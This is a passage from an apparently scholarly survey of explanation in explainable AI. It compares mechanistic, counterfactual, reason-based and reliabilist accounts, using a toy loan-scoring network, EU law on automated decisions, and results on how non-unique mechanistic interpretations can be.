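*Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) uses the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must not change Y's other causes, except those that X affects. Explaining why Y has a certain value requires the actual value of X and a general rule that relates changes in X to changes in Y. The rule must be correct for the actual case and for at least one other case in which Y would be different.

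For an opaque system b, Buijsman's version requires a rule G such that

G(x₁) ≈ b(x₁) and G(x₂) ≈ b(x₂), where b(x₁) ≠ b(x₂)

Here x₁ is the actual input, x₂ is some other input, and ≈ means the rule is accurate to within a chosen margin. One such rule for the loan network is "twice the spare income, minus three times the late payments after the first."

Buijsman argues that attributions usually fall short of this standard because they show which parts of the input matter but not how the output depends on them. He still thinks they are useful for finding faults, such as when a classifier meant to detect tanks relies on the sky.

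He objects that counterfactual explanations leave out the rule. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. "It wouldn't have broken if the ball had been slower" sounds like an explanation because people already know that fast objects break glass. "It wouldn't have broken if the Earth had been much heavier" is also true, because the ball would have dropped before reaching the window, but it baffles anyone who can't work out the physics. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have got the loan approved will probably guess at a rule, and may guess wrong.

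Buijsman is slightly too critical of attributions. Ana's slopes can serve as a rule for changing her score, and they correctly predict the effect of removing one late payment. That seems to be enough for the minimal definition. The slopes go wrong further from her actual application. With no late payments, they predict a score of 5, but the real score is 2 because the first late payment never counted. The rule based on the hidden units gets both cases right, so the important difference is how many cases each rule covers.

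Buijsman calls this explanatory depth. A deeper explanation answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Rules are deeper when they are more accurate or apply more broadly, and using more abstract variables often adds depth too. If a pigeon has learned to peck at red things, "it saw something red" is a better explanation than "it saw something scarlet", because it also covers crimson.

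Abstraction can go too far. Franklin-Hall considers the explanation that the pigeon saw "something stimulating", defined as a red object, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to part of the brain. This covers even more cases but is clearly worse. Buijsman therefore wants variables to be specific as well, leaving out whatever is irrelevant to the case. Spare income does well by these standards, while a table listing the score for every possible application is perfectly accurate but does badly because it has no abstraction.

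There are good reasons to expect mechanistic explanations to be deeper than attributions. Internal features can be more abstract than input fields, as a wheel is more abstract than a set of pixels. Researchers test these features with interventions, the method for identifying causes in Woodward's theory. Rabiza also expects the resulting rules to generalise across inputs.

Knowing the parts also helps answer questions about changing the network. The two versions of the loan network follow the same scoring rule, so an engineer who knows only that rule could not tell whether removing the penalty for late payments means changing one neuron or two.

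But Buijsman's account does not favour mechanisms as such. He accepts a decision tree that imitates an opaque system from the outside, provided it covers cases with different outputs. He also thinks an explanation is deeper if it applies to several systems, and by that standard a circuit can do worse than a simple remark about the data. His example is a classifier that recognised a tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers holding it, because anglers often posed with these fish in the training pictures. The general explanation is that the system learned an irrelevant correlation because it was the easiest way to improve accuracy. This also explains a hiring system that rejects women for engineering jobs, whereas a circuit that detects fingers explains only the fish classifier. For a developer deciding what data to collect, the broader explanation is probably more useful.

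### Who needs to know how it works

Zednik approaches the matter through the questions that people ask. He adapts a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr developed to study vision:

- What does the system do, in terms of which outputs go with which inputs?
- Why does it do that, in terms of the facts in the world that those inputs and outputs represent?
- How does it get from one to the other?
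- Where in the hardware does this happen?

In a bank, the staff who enter applications mainly ask what the system does. Executors, auditors and applicants mostly ask why. Developers ask how, and sometimes where. Mechanistic explanations mainly answer "how" questions. Zednik's example is a network that generates pictures of churches. Bau and colleagues found the units responsible for trees and removed the trees by switching those units off. They also improved the pictures by switching off units that produced blemishes.

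Questions about where something is physically located usually require information beyond a mechanistic explanation. For example, an explanation of the network won't tell an applicant which country her data is in. But if the network runs on special chips with a physical place for each neuron, finding a feature may also locate it in the hardware.

Auditors can often answer "why" questions about a network without knowing its mechanism. In a well-known but probably untrue story, a network learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather in the photographs. Zednik thinks a heatmap, which marks the pixels that most affected the output, would probably have revealed this by highlighting the clouds.

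Identifying what a network has learned to detect is harder when it isn't visible in the input, like a birthplace inferred from an address. Zednik imagines a loan system that has learned categories resembling character traits. An applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme might seem unremarkable to bank staff, while the system classifies him as foolhardy and therefore risky. Zednik treats finding such categories as a job for developers, but an auditor who asks why the system classified this man as risky also needs to know about them.

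### What the network has learned about the world

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished "how-opacity", which concerns the way training automatically changes the function a network computes, from "what-opacity", which concerns what the network has learned. Boge's "how" refers to training, whereas Zednik's refers to the finished system. Explaining the finished loan network does little to reduce how-opacity, because someone could understand both hidden units without knowing why training produced a network that ignores the first late payment. It reduces what-opacity much more, because it identifies what each unit responds to.

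What-opacity can remain even when a network is very successful. In a related paper, Boge quotes a January 2020 comment about AlphaFold by a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding project. The staff member wrote that AlphaFold had improved people's ability to predict a protein's structure from its sequence but not, directly, their understanding of how the two are related. It was very hard to work out which concepts the network was learning.

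To find out what a network has learned, researchers need to find a pattern inside it and work out what that pattern represents. Williams and colleagues call the pattern that carries information the "vehicle" and what it represents its "content". Researchers might show that changing a pattern affects the output, yet be unsure whether it represents cats or merely cat-shaped things. Philosophers have no agreed theory of what determines a pattern's content.

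Even a complete account of what a network has learned would not be an account of the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine scientists who explain a successful model in order to learn about what it predicts. They can check that the model's predictions match what happens and that the explanation matches the model. Neither check establishes that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes, and Oh and Jin argue that this would be true even if the predictions and the explanation were perfect. They add that people learn more from a circuit than from an attribution, but that what they learn is about the network.

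For example, the bank might find that its network penalises late payments and that its scores predict defaults very well. It could not conclude that paying late causes people to default, since losing a job might cause both. To find out, it would need evidence from outside the network, such as a trial in which some customers get help paying on time.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people have to understand a model before they can learn about the world from it. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses Emily Sullivan's argument that they do not. As Oh and Jin describe her view, an opaque model can still suggest how something might work if scientists connect it to the world in a suitable way. If she is right, scientists don't need a mechanistic explanation to learn about the world, and Oh and Jin show that having one is not enough. This matters more to scientists than to auditors,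 who want to know about the network itself.

### One decision and the whole system

The philosophers Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz distinguish explanatory understanding from objectual understanding, which is understanding a whole subject. Oh and Jin report that, for Beisbart and Räz, objectual understanding typically requires knowing about the subject and grasping the connections within it. It comes in degrees, and a person can have some without having an explanation. In the bank example, understanding why Ana did not get her loan is explanatory, and understanding the network that scored her is objectual.

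Understanding how a network produced one output does not guarantee understanding how it would treat other inputs. Someone who has traced Ana's score through the hidden units may not know what the network would do with Ben's application. Creel makes the general point that tracing one path through a program does not make the program transparent, since the only path anyone can follow might be one that leads straight to an error message.

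An auditor can also understand the network without understanding a particular decision, for example if she has not seen the application. This problem is more serious with large networks. Recovering the curve circuit improved people's understanding of InceptionV1 but did not fully explain any of its classifications. That may be enough for an engineer looking for general patterns, but it would not help much in an appeal against a single refusal.

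Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, separates explanations of particular outputs from explanations of general behaviour, and mechanistic explanations from social ones. A social explanation might make an output understandable to someone, or justify using the system. Yao argues that none of these can replace the others. Even a perfect account of the loan network, covering Ana, Ben and everyone else, would not settle whether a bank should use it.

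The table applies these distinctions to the loan network, assuming that someone knows what both hidden units do and how they affect the score.

| Kind of transparency or understanding | What the mechanistic explanation provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency | The scoring rule for every applicant | Nothing in this small network, but a great deal in a partly explained one |
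| Structural transparency | Which units carry the late-payment penalty | How the bank's software carries out the arithmetic |
| Run transparency | A way to recalculate Ana's score | Whether the clerk typed her debt correctly |
| Interpretability | Formulas that an engineer can analyse | Whether Ana can follow them |
| Comprehensibility | A way to check a written reason | The wording of a reason that Ana would understand |
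| Explanatory depth | Scores for new applicants and for edited versions of the network | Whether other banks' networks follow the same rule |
| What the system does | Which score goes with which application | What score the bank requires for a loan |
| Why it does it | Which facts about applicants the units track | Whether those facts are a fair basis for lending |
| How it does it | The steps from application to score | Nothing in this small network |
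| Where it does it | Nothing about the hardware | Which machine, in which country, ran the calculation |
| How training shaped it | Only the end result | Why training led it to ignore the first late payment |
| What it has learned | That late payments after the first lower the score | Whether paying late causes people to default |
| Understanding one decision | How Ana's second late payment outweighed her spare income | Why the bank set its threshold at 1 |
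| Understanding the system | One account that covers both Ana and Ben | Whether the bank should use the system at all |

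## Arguments that a decision needs a different explanation, or none

Mechanistic explanations are slow and expensive to produce, and several philosophers and computer scientists doubt that decisions like Ana's need them. Some would explain the decision differently or replace the network with a simpler model. Others think a good enough track record makes explanation unnecessary.

### Reasons instead of causes

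Ana's second late payment activated h2, which lowered her score. This helped cause the refusal but doesn't show that it was justified. To judge that, she would have to know what counts as prudent and fair lending, which nobody can learn by studying the network. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that people assessing a decision often need only the kind of explanation they give each other every day, in terms of beliefs and goals.

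He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, whereas tracking the electrons in its circuits would take far too long. The player doesn't have to settle what beliefs and desires really are. The loan network's goal would be to predict who will default, and its beliefs would include the facts on Ana's form and the generalisations that training produced, such as that people who repeatedly pay late tend to default.

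People already accept explanations like this from human officials. In Zerilli's example, a council that restricts building heights could in theory scan its members' brains before the vote, but residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that swayed most members. Brains are at least as hard to read as neural networks, so he sees no general reason to demand more of a machine that does an official's job. He does require that an explanation help people predict the system's other outputs at least as well as officials' stated reasons help predict their other decisions. Without that check, nobody could tell whether the stated reason had anything to do with the decision.

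One of his cases is a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in snow. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on snow. Because snow is not a property of wolves, anyone who learns this can dismiss the classification as unjustified without knowing which layer detected the snow.

Mechanists can reply that prediction is a weak check when two properties usually occur together. Suppose that almost all of the bank's late payers had also moved house recently. "The bank refused her because she moved house" would then predict most refusals correctly, although the network has no information about house moves. Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, and an explanation wrongly cites race. He calls this explanation misleading "in some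 measure" but still valuable if it predicts the scores. That is hard to accept when a prisoner wants to contest his score, because he could waste an appeal on the wrong complaint. Complaining that the system used his race is different from complaining that it used his record in a way that disadvantages people of his race.

An auditor can often settle such a question without looking inside the model. She can change the late payments in the application, leaving the address as it is, and see whether the score changes. She has to look inside only for a property that has no input field of its own, such as an inferred birthplace.

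The comparison with human officials is also only partly reassuring. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, draws the same comparison and cites studies by Bilalić and colleagues in which experts' attention often diverged from the reasoning they reported. Oh concludes that people can be reliable without explaining themselves accurately. One could equally conclude that officials' reasons should be checked more than they are. Nobody can routinely check an official's reasons against her brain, but a bank can inspect the inside of its network, and a fault there may affect thousands of applicants. The standard of explanation expected of officials is therefore better treated as a minimum for networks than as a maximum.

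Zerilli also assumes that machine learning systems have no hidden motives, so people can take their "reasons" in good faith. This assumption is reasonable for a network that only produces a risk score, but much less safe for a language model that writes out its own reasons, because those may not be what produced its answer.

He accepts that engineers need deeper explanations to fix malfunctions and improve performance, so he disagrees with the mechanists less than his title might suggest. He is still right in his main claim that Ana should get reasons she can assess, and that a description of hidden units is no substitute. But he underestimates how hard it can be to confirm that the reasons she gets are the real ones.

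### Reliability without explanation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a medical algorithm's result without knowing how the algorithm works, if there is good evidence that it is reliable, such as careful testing and a history of success. They call this view computational reliabilism. According to *Transparent AI* (2021), a commentary on their paper, they don't rely on transparency instead because they think tools such as an interpretable predictor, a simpler model that stands in for the opaque one, cannot fully overcome its opacity.

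The philosopher Maya Krishnan made a related argument in 2020: people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal, such as detecting discrimination, and they can often achieve that goal in another way. For example, a regulator can compare a bank's refusals across groups of similar applicants without knowing anything about the model's hidden units.

Testing can support strong conclusions. Suppose a bank runs 3,000 randomly chosen applications through a new model, checks every result and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were one in a thousand, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

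But this conclusion applies only to applicants like those in the test. Suppose the loan network had a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, late payments − 12), which adds 50 times its value to the score, and nobody in the test had more than 12 late payments. The unit would not change any of the test results. But an applicant with Ana's income and debt and 13 late payments would score 2 − 36 + 50 = 16 and get the loan. An engineer who had read the formulas would have predicted this. Kästner and Crook's argument from safety depends on cases like this.

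A reliabilist can sensibly answer that the bank should use the model only where it has tested it. Staff could decide by hand on anyone with more than 12 late payments. Keeping to tested cases gets harder as the number of input fields grows, because an applicant can be ordinary in every field and still have a combination that nobody tested. Mechanists also have a problem, because a partial explanation of a large network might miss its equivalent of h3.

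Lending raises a further difficulty for arguments from reliability. A bank finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Its records could look excellent even if it were turning away many good customers, and they contain no direct evidence about Ana. A mechanistic explanation wouldn't supply that evidence either. The bank would have to lend to some people like Ana to learn whether they repay.

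Durán and Jongsma are right that reliability can justify believing an output, provided that someone has measured it on the relevant cases. Reliability does not settle whether to act on the output, and they accept that ethical concerns remain even when the results are trustworthy. For example, a network might predict loan defaults accurately from applicants' birthplaces, but birthplace would still be an unacceptable reason to refuse someone a loan.

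### Evidence that links the model to the world

Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that "link uncertainty", rather than opacity, limits how much people can learn from a machine learning model. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

In one of Zerilli's examples, a system finds that patients with asthma are more likely than others to recover from pneumonia. Doctors treat these patients more aggressively when they arrive with pneumonia, which improves their chances. The asthma itself probably doesn't protect them. If researchers traced every step from "asthma" to "low risk" inside the system, they would have an accurate account of what it does, but the account would leave out the treatment, which they would have to learn about from the doctors.

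The mechanist can answer that somebody had to notice the system's reliance on asthma before anyone could investigate it. Oh makes a similar point about explanation methods in general, arguing that they don't remove link uncertainty but help people manage it by turning a model's computations into testable claims. In the pneumonia case, an attribution would have been enough to reveal the reliance, because asthma was one of the input fields. Looking inside would be more useful for a network that had learned some unnamed category, like Zednik's foolhardy borrowers, since researchers cannot investigate a category they don't know exists.

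Zerilli points out that a system may rely on a correlation that seems bizarre and that no existing knowledge explains. In that case, even quite a rich explanation of the system may not help a reviewer decide whether to trust it. But Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss the correlation just because it is counterintuitive.

Sullivan seems right about learning from models, and her point matters for decisions too. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low risk scores would make a dangerous mistake that a better circuit diagram would not correct. But opacity is still an obstacle for auditors, because their questions are about the network itself.

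### Explanations that are partly false

Physics students learn to treat a gas as points that do not attract each other. No real gas is like that, but the simplification helps students understand why squeezing a gas raises its pressure. Some philosophers defend simplified explanations of AI systems in the same way. According to Oh and Jin, Andrés Páez doubts that understanding why something happened always requires a strictly true explanation, given how much scientists rely on idealisation. Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that methods such as LIME produce idealised models, which can give people real understanding despite their inaccuracies.

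Oh proposes a standard for such explanations called "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the explanation openly states. He also excludes methods that do no better than random guessing. The loan network shows how stating the limits helps. Ana's slopes from earlier, together with their constant, give this formula:

score ≈ 2·(income − debt) − 3·late payments + 3

The formula gives the correct score of −1 for Ana, but it gives −6 for Ben, whose real score is 0. It is false as a description of the whole network, but exactly right when restricted to applicants with at least one late payment and an income at least as high as their debt.

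The conditions mark the points at which h1 and h2 start to respond. This gives the mechanist a good reply, because someone who knows the parts of a network can say where a simplification will stop working. With only the simplification, they would have to find out by trial and error.

This advantage shrinks as networks grow. Two hidden units divide applicants into at most four groups, each with its own formula. A single layer of a hundred such units, with the same three input fields, could divide them into up to 166,751. Nobody could use a list that long, so mechanists have to simplify too, and their explanations of real networks are also partly false. An explanation based on autoencoder features, for example, leaves out whatever the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Both sides therefore need to test how far their simplifications hold.

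Oh and Jin (2026) are stricter about what scientists can conclude from explaining a successful model. On the "strong reading", the explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works. On the "weak reading", it offers only a possible account worth investigating. They reject the strong reading unless there is evidence from elsewhere, and they think even the weak reading needs outside support. This could be an existing theory, evidence from similar systems that scientists already understand, or a way to test the idea on the phenomenon itself. Without that support, scientists cannot tell which of the model's features matter in the world and which are useful accidents of the training data.

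They observe that scientists already behave as if this were true. A researcher who trained an accurate network and found that it relied on some feature would read the relevant literature and run further experiments before publishing a claim about the underlying mechanism.

This restricts Oh's earlier defence of simplified explanations but does not refute it, because that defence already required scientists to test their interpretations. The same restriction applies to circuits as much as to attributions, so it does not help the mechanists. A simplified explanation can still help someone understand a model, but how much it helps will depend on whether they know its limits.

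### Building a simpler model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes settings and instead use models simple enough to read. She reasoned that an explanation added afterwards could replace the model if it matched the model perfectly, and would otherwise be wrong about some cases, possibly including the affected person's.

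The loan network fits this argument well. Its complete mechanistic explanation is a short scoring rule, which a bank could use instead of the network. Mechanists might reply that the analysis was still useful because it is how the bank found the rule. That is fair, but it makes reverse-engineering a way to find a simple model rather than an alternative to using one.

Zerilli argues that an explanation isn't misleading just because it doesn't match the model perfectly, since people give each other idealised explanations all the time. This is a good answer when the opaque model is worth having, but a weaker one when a readable model would do as well. Zerilli cites a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid of a US risk assessment tool that used 137 variables. The study found that a simple model using only age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as the tool did. Zerilli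 uses the study to show that knowing a couple of facts about an offender can be enough to predict a tool's output, but it compared how accurately the two models predicted reoffending, so it supports Rudin more than Zerilli.

However, even simple kinds of model can be hard to understand. Zerilli calls a system "fathomable" if a person can grasp all of it at once, and "intelligible" if they can inspect it piece by piece. A short list of rules is fathomable, but a list of several thousand is only intelligible. Yao adds that even a readable model needs checks to confirm that it works correctly, and that its outputs may not make sense to the people it affects.

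For some tasks, such as answering questions in ordinary language, nobody has a simple model that works nearly as well as a neural network. Mechanistic explanations have most to offer there. Rudin's argument is very strong when a bank makes decisions from a few well-chosen fields, and the bank ought to show that an opaque network predicts defaults better by enough to justify using it. If it can't, it has little reason to pay researchers to find circuits in the network.

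### The overall pattern of connections

In the eighteenth century, people in Königsberg wondered whether they could take a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. They couldn't, because such a walk is possible only if at most two pieces of land have an odd number of bridges, and all four pieces did. This explanation uses only the pattern of connections, so it would be the same whatever the bridges were made of.

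Charles Rathkopf argued in 2018 that explanations based on networks of connections can work for systems that scientists cannot break down into parts with separate functions. In Daniel Kostić's general account of such "topological" explanations, a system has some property because of the shape of its network, and would lack the property if the shape were different. If large neural networks cannot be broken down into such parts, as Rabiza fears, topological explanations would be an attractive alternative to mechanistic ones.

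An engineer can learn something useful about the loan network from a diagram of its connections, without doing any calculations. Late payments reach the score only through h2, so disconnecting h2 must remove their entire influence, whatever the weights are.

But the same diagram would fit a network in which h2 had a weight of +3, where paying late would count in an applicant's favour. Explaining why the bank refused Ana requires knowing what the connections do as well as where they go. Adding the weights to the diagram would fix this, but the result would be close to an ordinary mechanistic explanation, which already covers how the parts are organised.

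Developers also often connect every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next. A diagram of these connections without their weights looks the same before and after training, so it cannot explain what the network learned. Any informative pattern has to be in the weights. Topological explanations might still account for properties of a whole network, such as how well it works after losing some neurons, but they look much less promising for single decisions.

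### What the law requires

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people rights over automated decisions about them, including the right under Article 15(1)(h) to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Yao noted in 2021 that scholars disagreed about whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation and, if so, what kind.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had arrived at her score, it told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient in 2019, but CK received no further information, and a court in Vienna eventually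 had to decide what information the company owed her.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the data about CK that the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value of each factor in her case, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

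The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025. Its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The summary suggests that companies could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm alone is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

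The suggested explanation is a counterfactual, much like those Wachter and colleagues proposed. The bank could provide one by telling Ana that she would have got the loan with one fewer late payment. A circuit diagram would probably fail for the same reason as an algorithm. So the ruling favours those who want simple explanations for decision subjects.

Mechanistic explanations could still help establish what was "actually applied", because a company might sincerely send out a description that doesn't match what its network does. CK's expert wanted to deal with this problem by comparing scores, which should work well for a fixed formula with a modest number of factors, but less well for a large neural network, whose formula nobody can read. The ruling also creates a suitable audience for a more technical account. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it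 to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority's experts could examine the network's internals at that stage, without the company having to publish anything.

The GDPR provisions mainly concern decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. A person affected by such a decision has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

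Much of what Article 86 requires the bank to explain is not in the network. To explain the system's role, the bank would have to say whether a loan officer could overrule the score and how often officers do so. A mechanistic explanation might help the bank identify the main elements of the decision or check its account of them. For Ana, those elements are her late payments, her limited spare income and the threshold of 1, which is part of the bank's procedure.

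It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. According to a timeline by FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, an amendment that summer did not change this date. Article 86 has no separate starting date, so formally it is already in force. But the same amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. If someone asked a bank for an explanation under Article 86 in December 2026, the bank might reply that its system does not legally count as high-risk yet.

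The amendment also postponed Article 14, which covers human oversight. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using its existing network for years without having to follow Article 14.

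Once it applies, the limitations that overseers must be able to understand would include a hidden unit that rewards applicants for having more than 12 late payments. A one-line warning would be enough to inform them, whether it came from an engineer who had found the unit or a tester who had found the fault by luck. Mechanistic research could make an important contribution by finding such faults, but overseers would learn of its findings second-hand.

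None of these provisions requires an account of a system's internal parts. This is good evidence about what lawmakers and judges think people are entitled to, but weaker evidence about what makes a system safe, because lawmakers cannot require every bank to supply knowledge that researchers do not yet know how to produce.

### Whether pluralism ends the dispute

Explanatory pluralism is the obvious way to reconcile these positions. It holds that different questions need different kinds of explanation and that no one kind is best for all of them. Yao's division between mechanistic and social explanations is one version of it.

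Yao compares explaining an AI system with investigating a plane crash. The flight recorder may show which readings were abnormal, but investigators also have to look at the crew, the maintenance and the regulations. Their report should help prevent another accident, and they have to answer to the public and to bereaved families. Yao recommends that researchers call their methods for exposing a model's workings "AI model diagnostics", so that nobody mistakes them for a full explanation of the system.

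Pluralism removes much of the disagreement. Zerilli writes about people who want to know whether a decision was justified, and Sullivan about scientists who want to understand the world. Neither aim conflicts with an engineer's need to know which hidden unit to change. Someone who accepts this can still say that mechanistic explanations are the best kind for her job.

But pluralists can disagree about whether one kind of explanation needs the support of another. Yao thinks that an explanation people can understand should rest on an accurate diagnosis of what the model did. Zerilli thinks that a short explanation which predicts the system's behaviour is often good enough without a fuller account behind it. They would give a bank different advice about the letter it sends to Ana. Yao counts LIME and heatmaps as diagnostic methods, though, so the bank could follow his advice without finding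 a circuit.

Rudin's challenge also still stands, because she is asking what the bank should build. If opaque models need several kinds of explanation, that only strengthens her case for avoiding them.

Pluralism also does little to help anyone with a limited budget choose between methods. A bank that can afford six months of either testing or reverse-engineering, but not both, needs to know which would find more of the faults that matter, and whether two teams that reverse-engineered the same network would reach the same explanation.

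## Mathematical results and null tests on whether an explanation is unique

Two teams could reverse-engineer the same bank's network with the same method, make no mistakes, and still reach different explanations. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to mechanistic explanations, where an explanation is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. An auditor who reports "the" mechanism behind a refusal assumes that no other mechanism would pass her tests.

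### Matching an algorithm to a network

Some of the strictest criteria come from the theory of causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a short, understandable algorithm faithfully simplifies a network's low-level details.

To find out, a researcher first writes the algorithm as a list of variables, with a rule for computing each one from the others. She then assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups, and a map that translates the group's activations into the variable's values. She may leave some neurons out. The algorithm matches the network if intervening on the neurons and then translating always gives the same result as making the matching intervention in the algorithm:

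translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

The usual intervention swaps activations between two inputs. The researcher runs the network on a "source" input and records the activations of one group, then runs it on a "base" input with those activations pasted in. She makes the same swap with the matching variable in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the source and base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score only measures whether the two agree without an intervention.

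When a feature involves several neurons, the researcher first uses a reversible map to describe the layer in new coordinates, then swaps one coordinate and converts back. In the second layer of the loan network, the new coordinates would be spare income (2a − b) and late payments after the first (b − a).

Another small network shows how two algorithms can both pass. Suppose a bank flags an application for a manual check when two credit agencies disagree about whether the applicant has ever defaulted. The input x is 1 if the first agency reports a default and 0 otherwise, and y does the same for the second agency. This task is known as XOR, or "exclusive or". The network has two hidden layers:

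- p = max(0, x − y), q = max(0, y − x), s = max(0, x + y − 1)
- o = p + q + s, n = s
- score = o − n, and the bank flags the application if the score is at least 1

| x | y | p | q | s | o | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One team proposes an "either-alone" formula, which flags an application if the first agency alone reports a default or if the second alone does. They assign the first condition to p and the second to q. To test p, they take an applicant whom neither agency reports and replace p with its value for an applicant whom only the first agency reports. The formula predicts a flag, and the network's score rises from 0 to 1. Every other swap also matches the formula's prediction, because s cancels out and the score always equals p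 + q.

Another team proposes a "not-both" formula, which flags the application if at least one agency reports a default, but not if both do. They assign the first condition to o and the second to n. For an applicant whom only the first agency reports, they paste in n from an applicant whom both report. The formula predicts no flag, and the score falls from 1 to 0. The results of all their other swaps also match the formula's predictions. Both formulas have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, so their accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

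### Counting the explanations of very small networks

Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem in trained networks. One network, which they trained to compute XOR, had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

They tried both of the field's main strategies. One is to find a circuit first and then work out what it does. They kept every subnetwork that got all the answers right when run by itself, then looked for ways to read each of its neurons as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 such circuits with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

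The other strategy is to propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR but tried only two. They found 159 places where one of the two matched the network perfectly under swaps, and each formula had some of these matches. So the tests did not determine which circuit produced the output, what a given circuit computed, which algorithm the network followed, or where in the network a given algorithm was.

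The totals probably overstate the real disagreement. For example, a working circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as another circuit. Running a circuit by itself is also a weak test, since it shows that those parts could perform the task but not that the full network relies on them. But both formulas also passed the swap test, which is stronger.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one algorithm-first match, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. Networks that learned several logic tasks at once had fewer explanations, but the number stopped falling significantly beyond four tasks.

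Méloux and colleagues could not completely search a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Any of these could complete a working circuit in the earlier layers.

### Maps of unlimited complexity

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the reversible map between network and algorithm can be as complicated as anyone likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five conditions:

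- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign to the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result holds because a layer that keeps all the information about the input contains enough to compute what the algorithm would do after a swap. A complicated enough map can do this computation itself and then select a pattern of activity that produces the required output. The map then contains the algorithm, so the network does not have to follow it.

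The theorem does not apply to the loan network because the network loses information when Ben and many other applicants all produce zeros in both hidden units. Language models seem to come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Kristi and Juana, and then have one give something to the other. If Kristi gives away a mango, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The candidate algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the right one. With a complicated map, it matched models with random weights at 100% interchange intervention accuracy. It also matched the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes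 that the network can do the task.

Findings about where a computation happens also disappeared when the maps were more complicated. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, linear maps, which use only weighted sums of activations, matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third. More flexible maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so the drop with linear maps doesn't establish that the network had finished using the algorithm's variables by the third layer.

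### When two explanations count as the same

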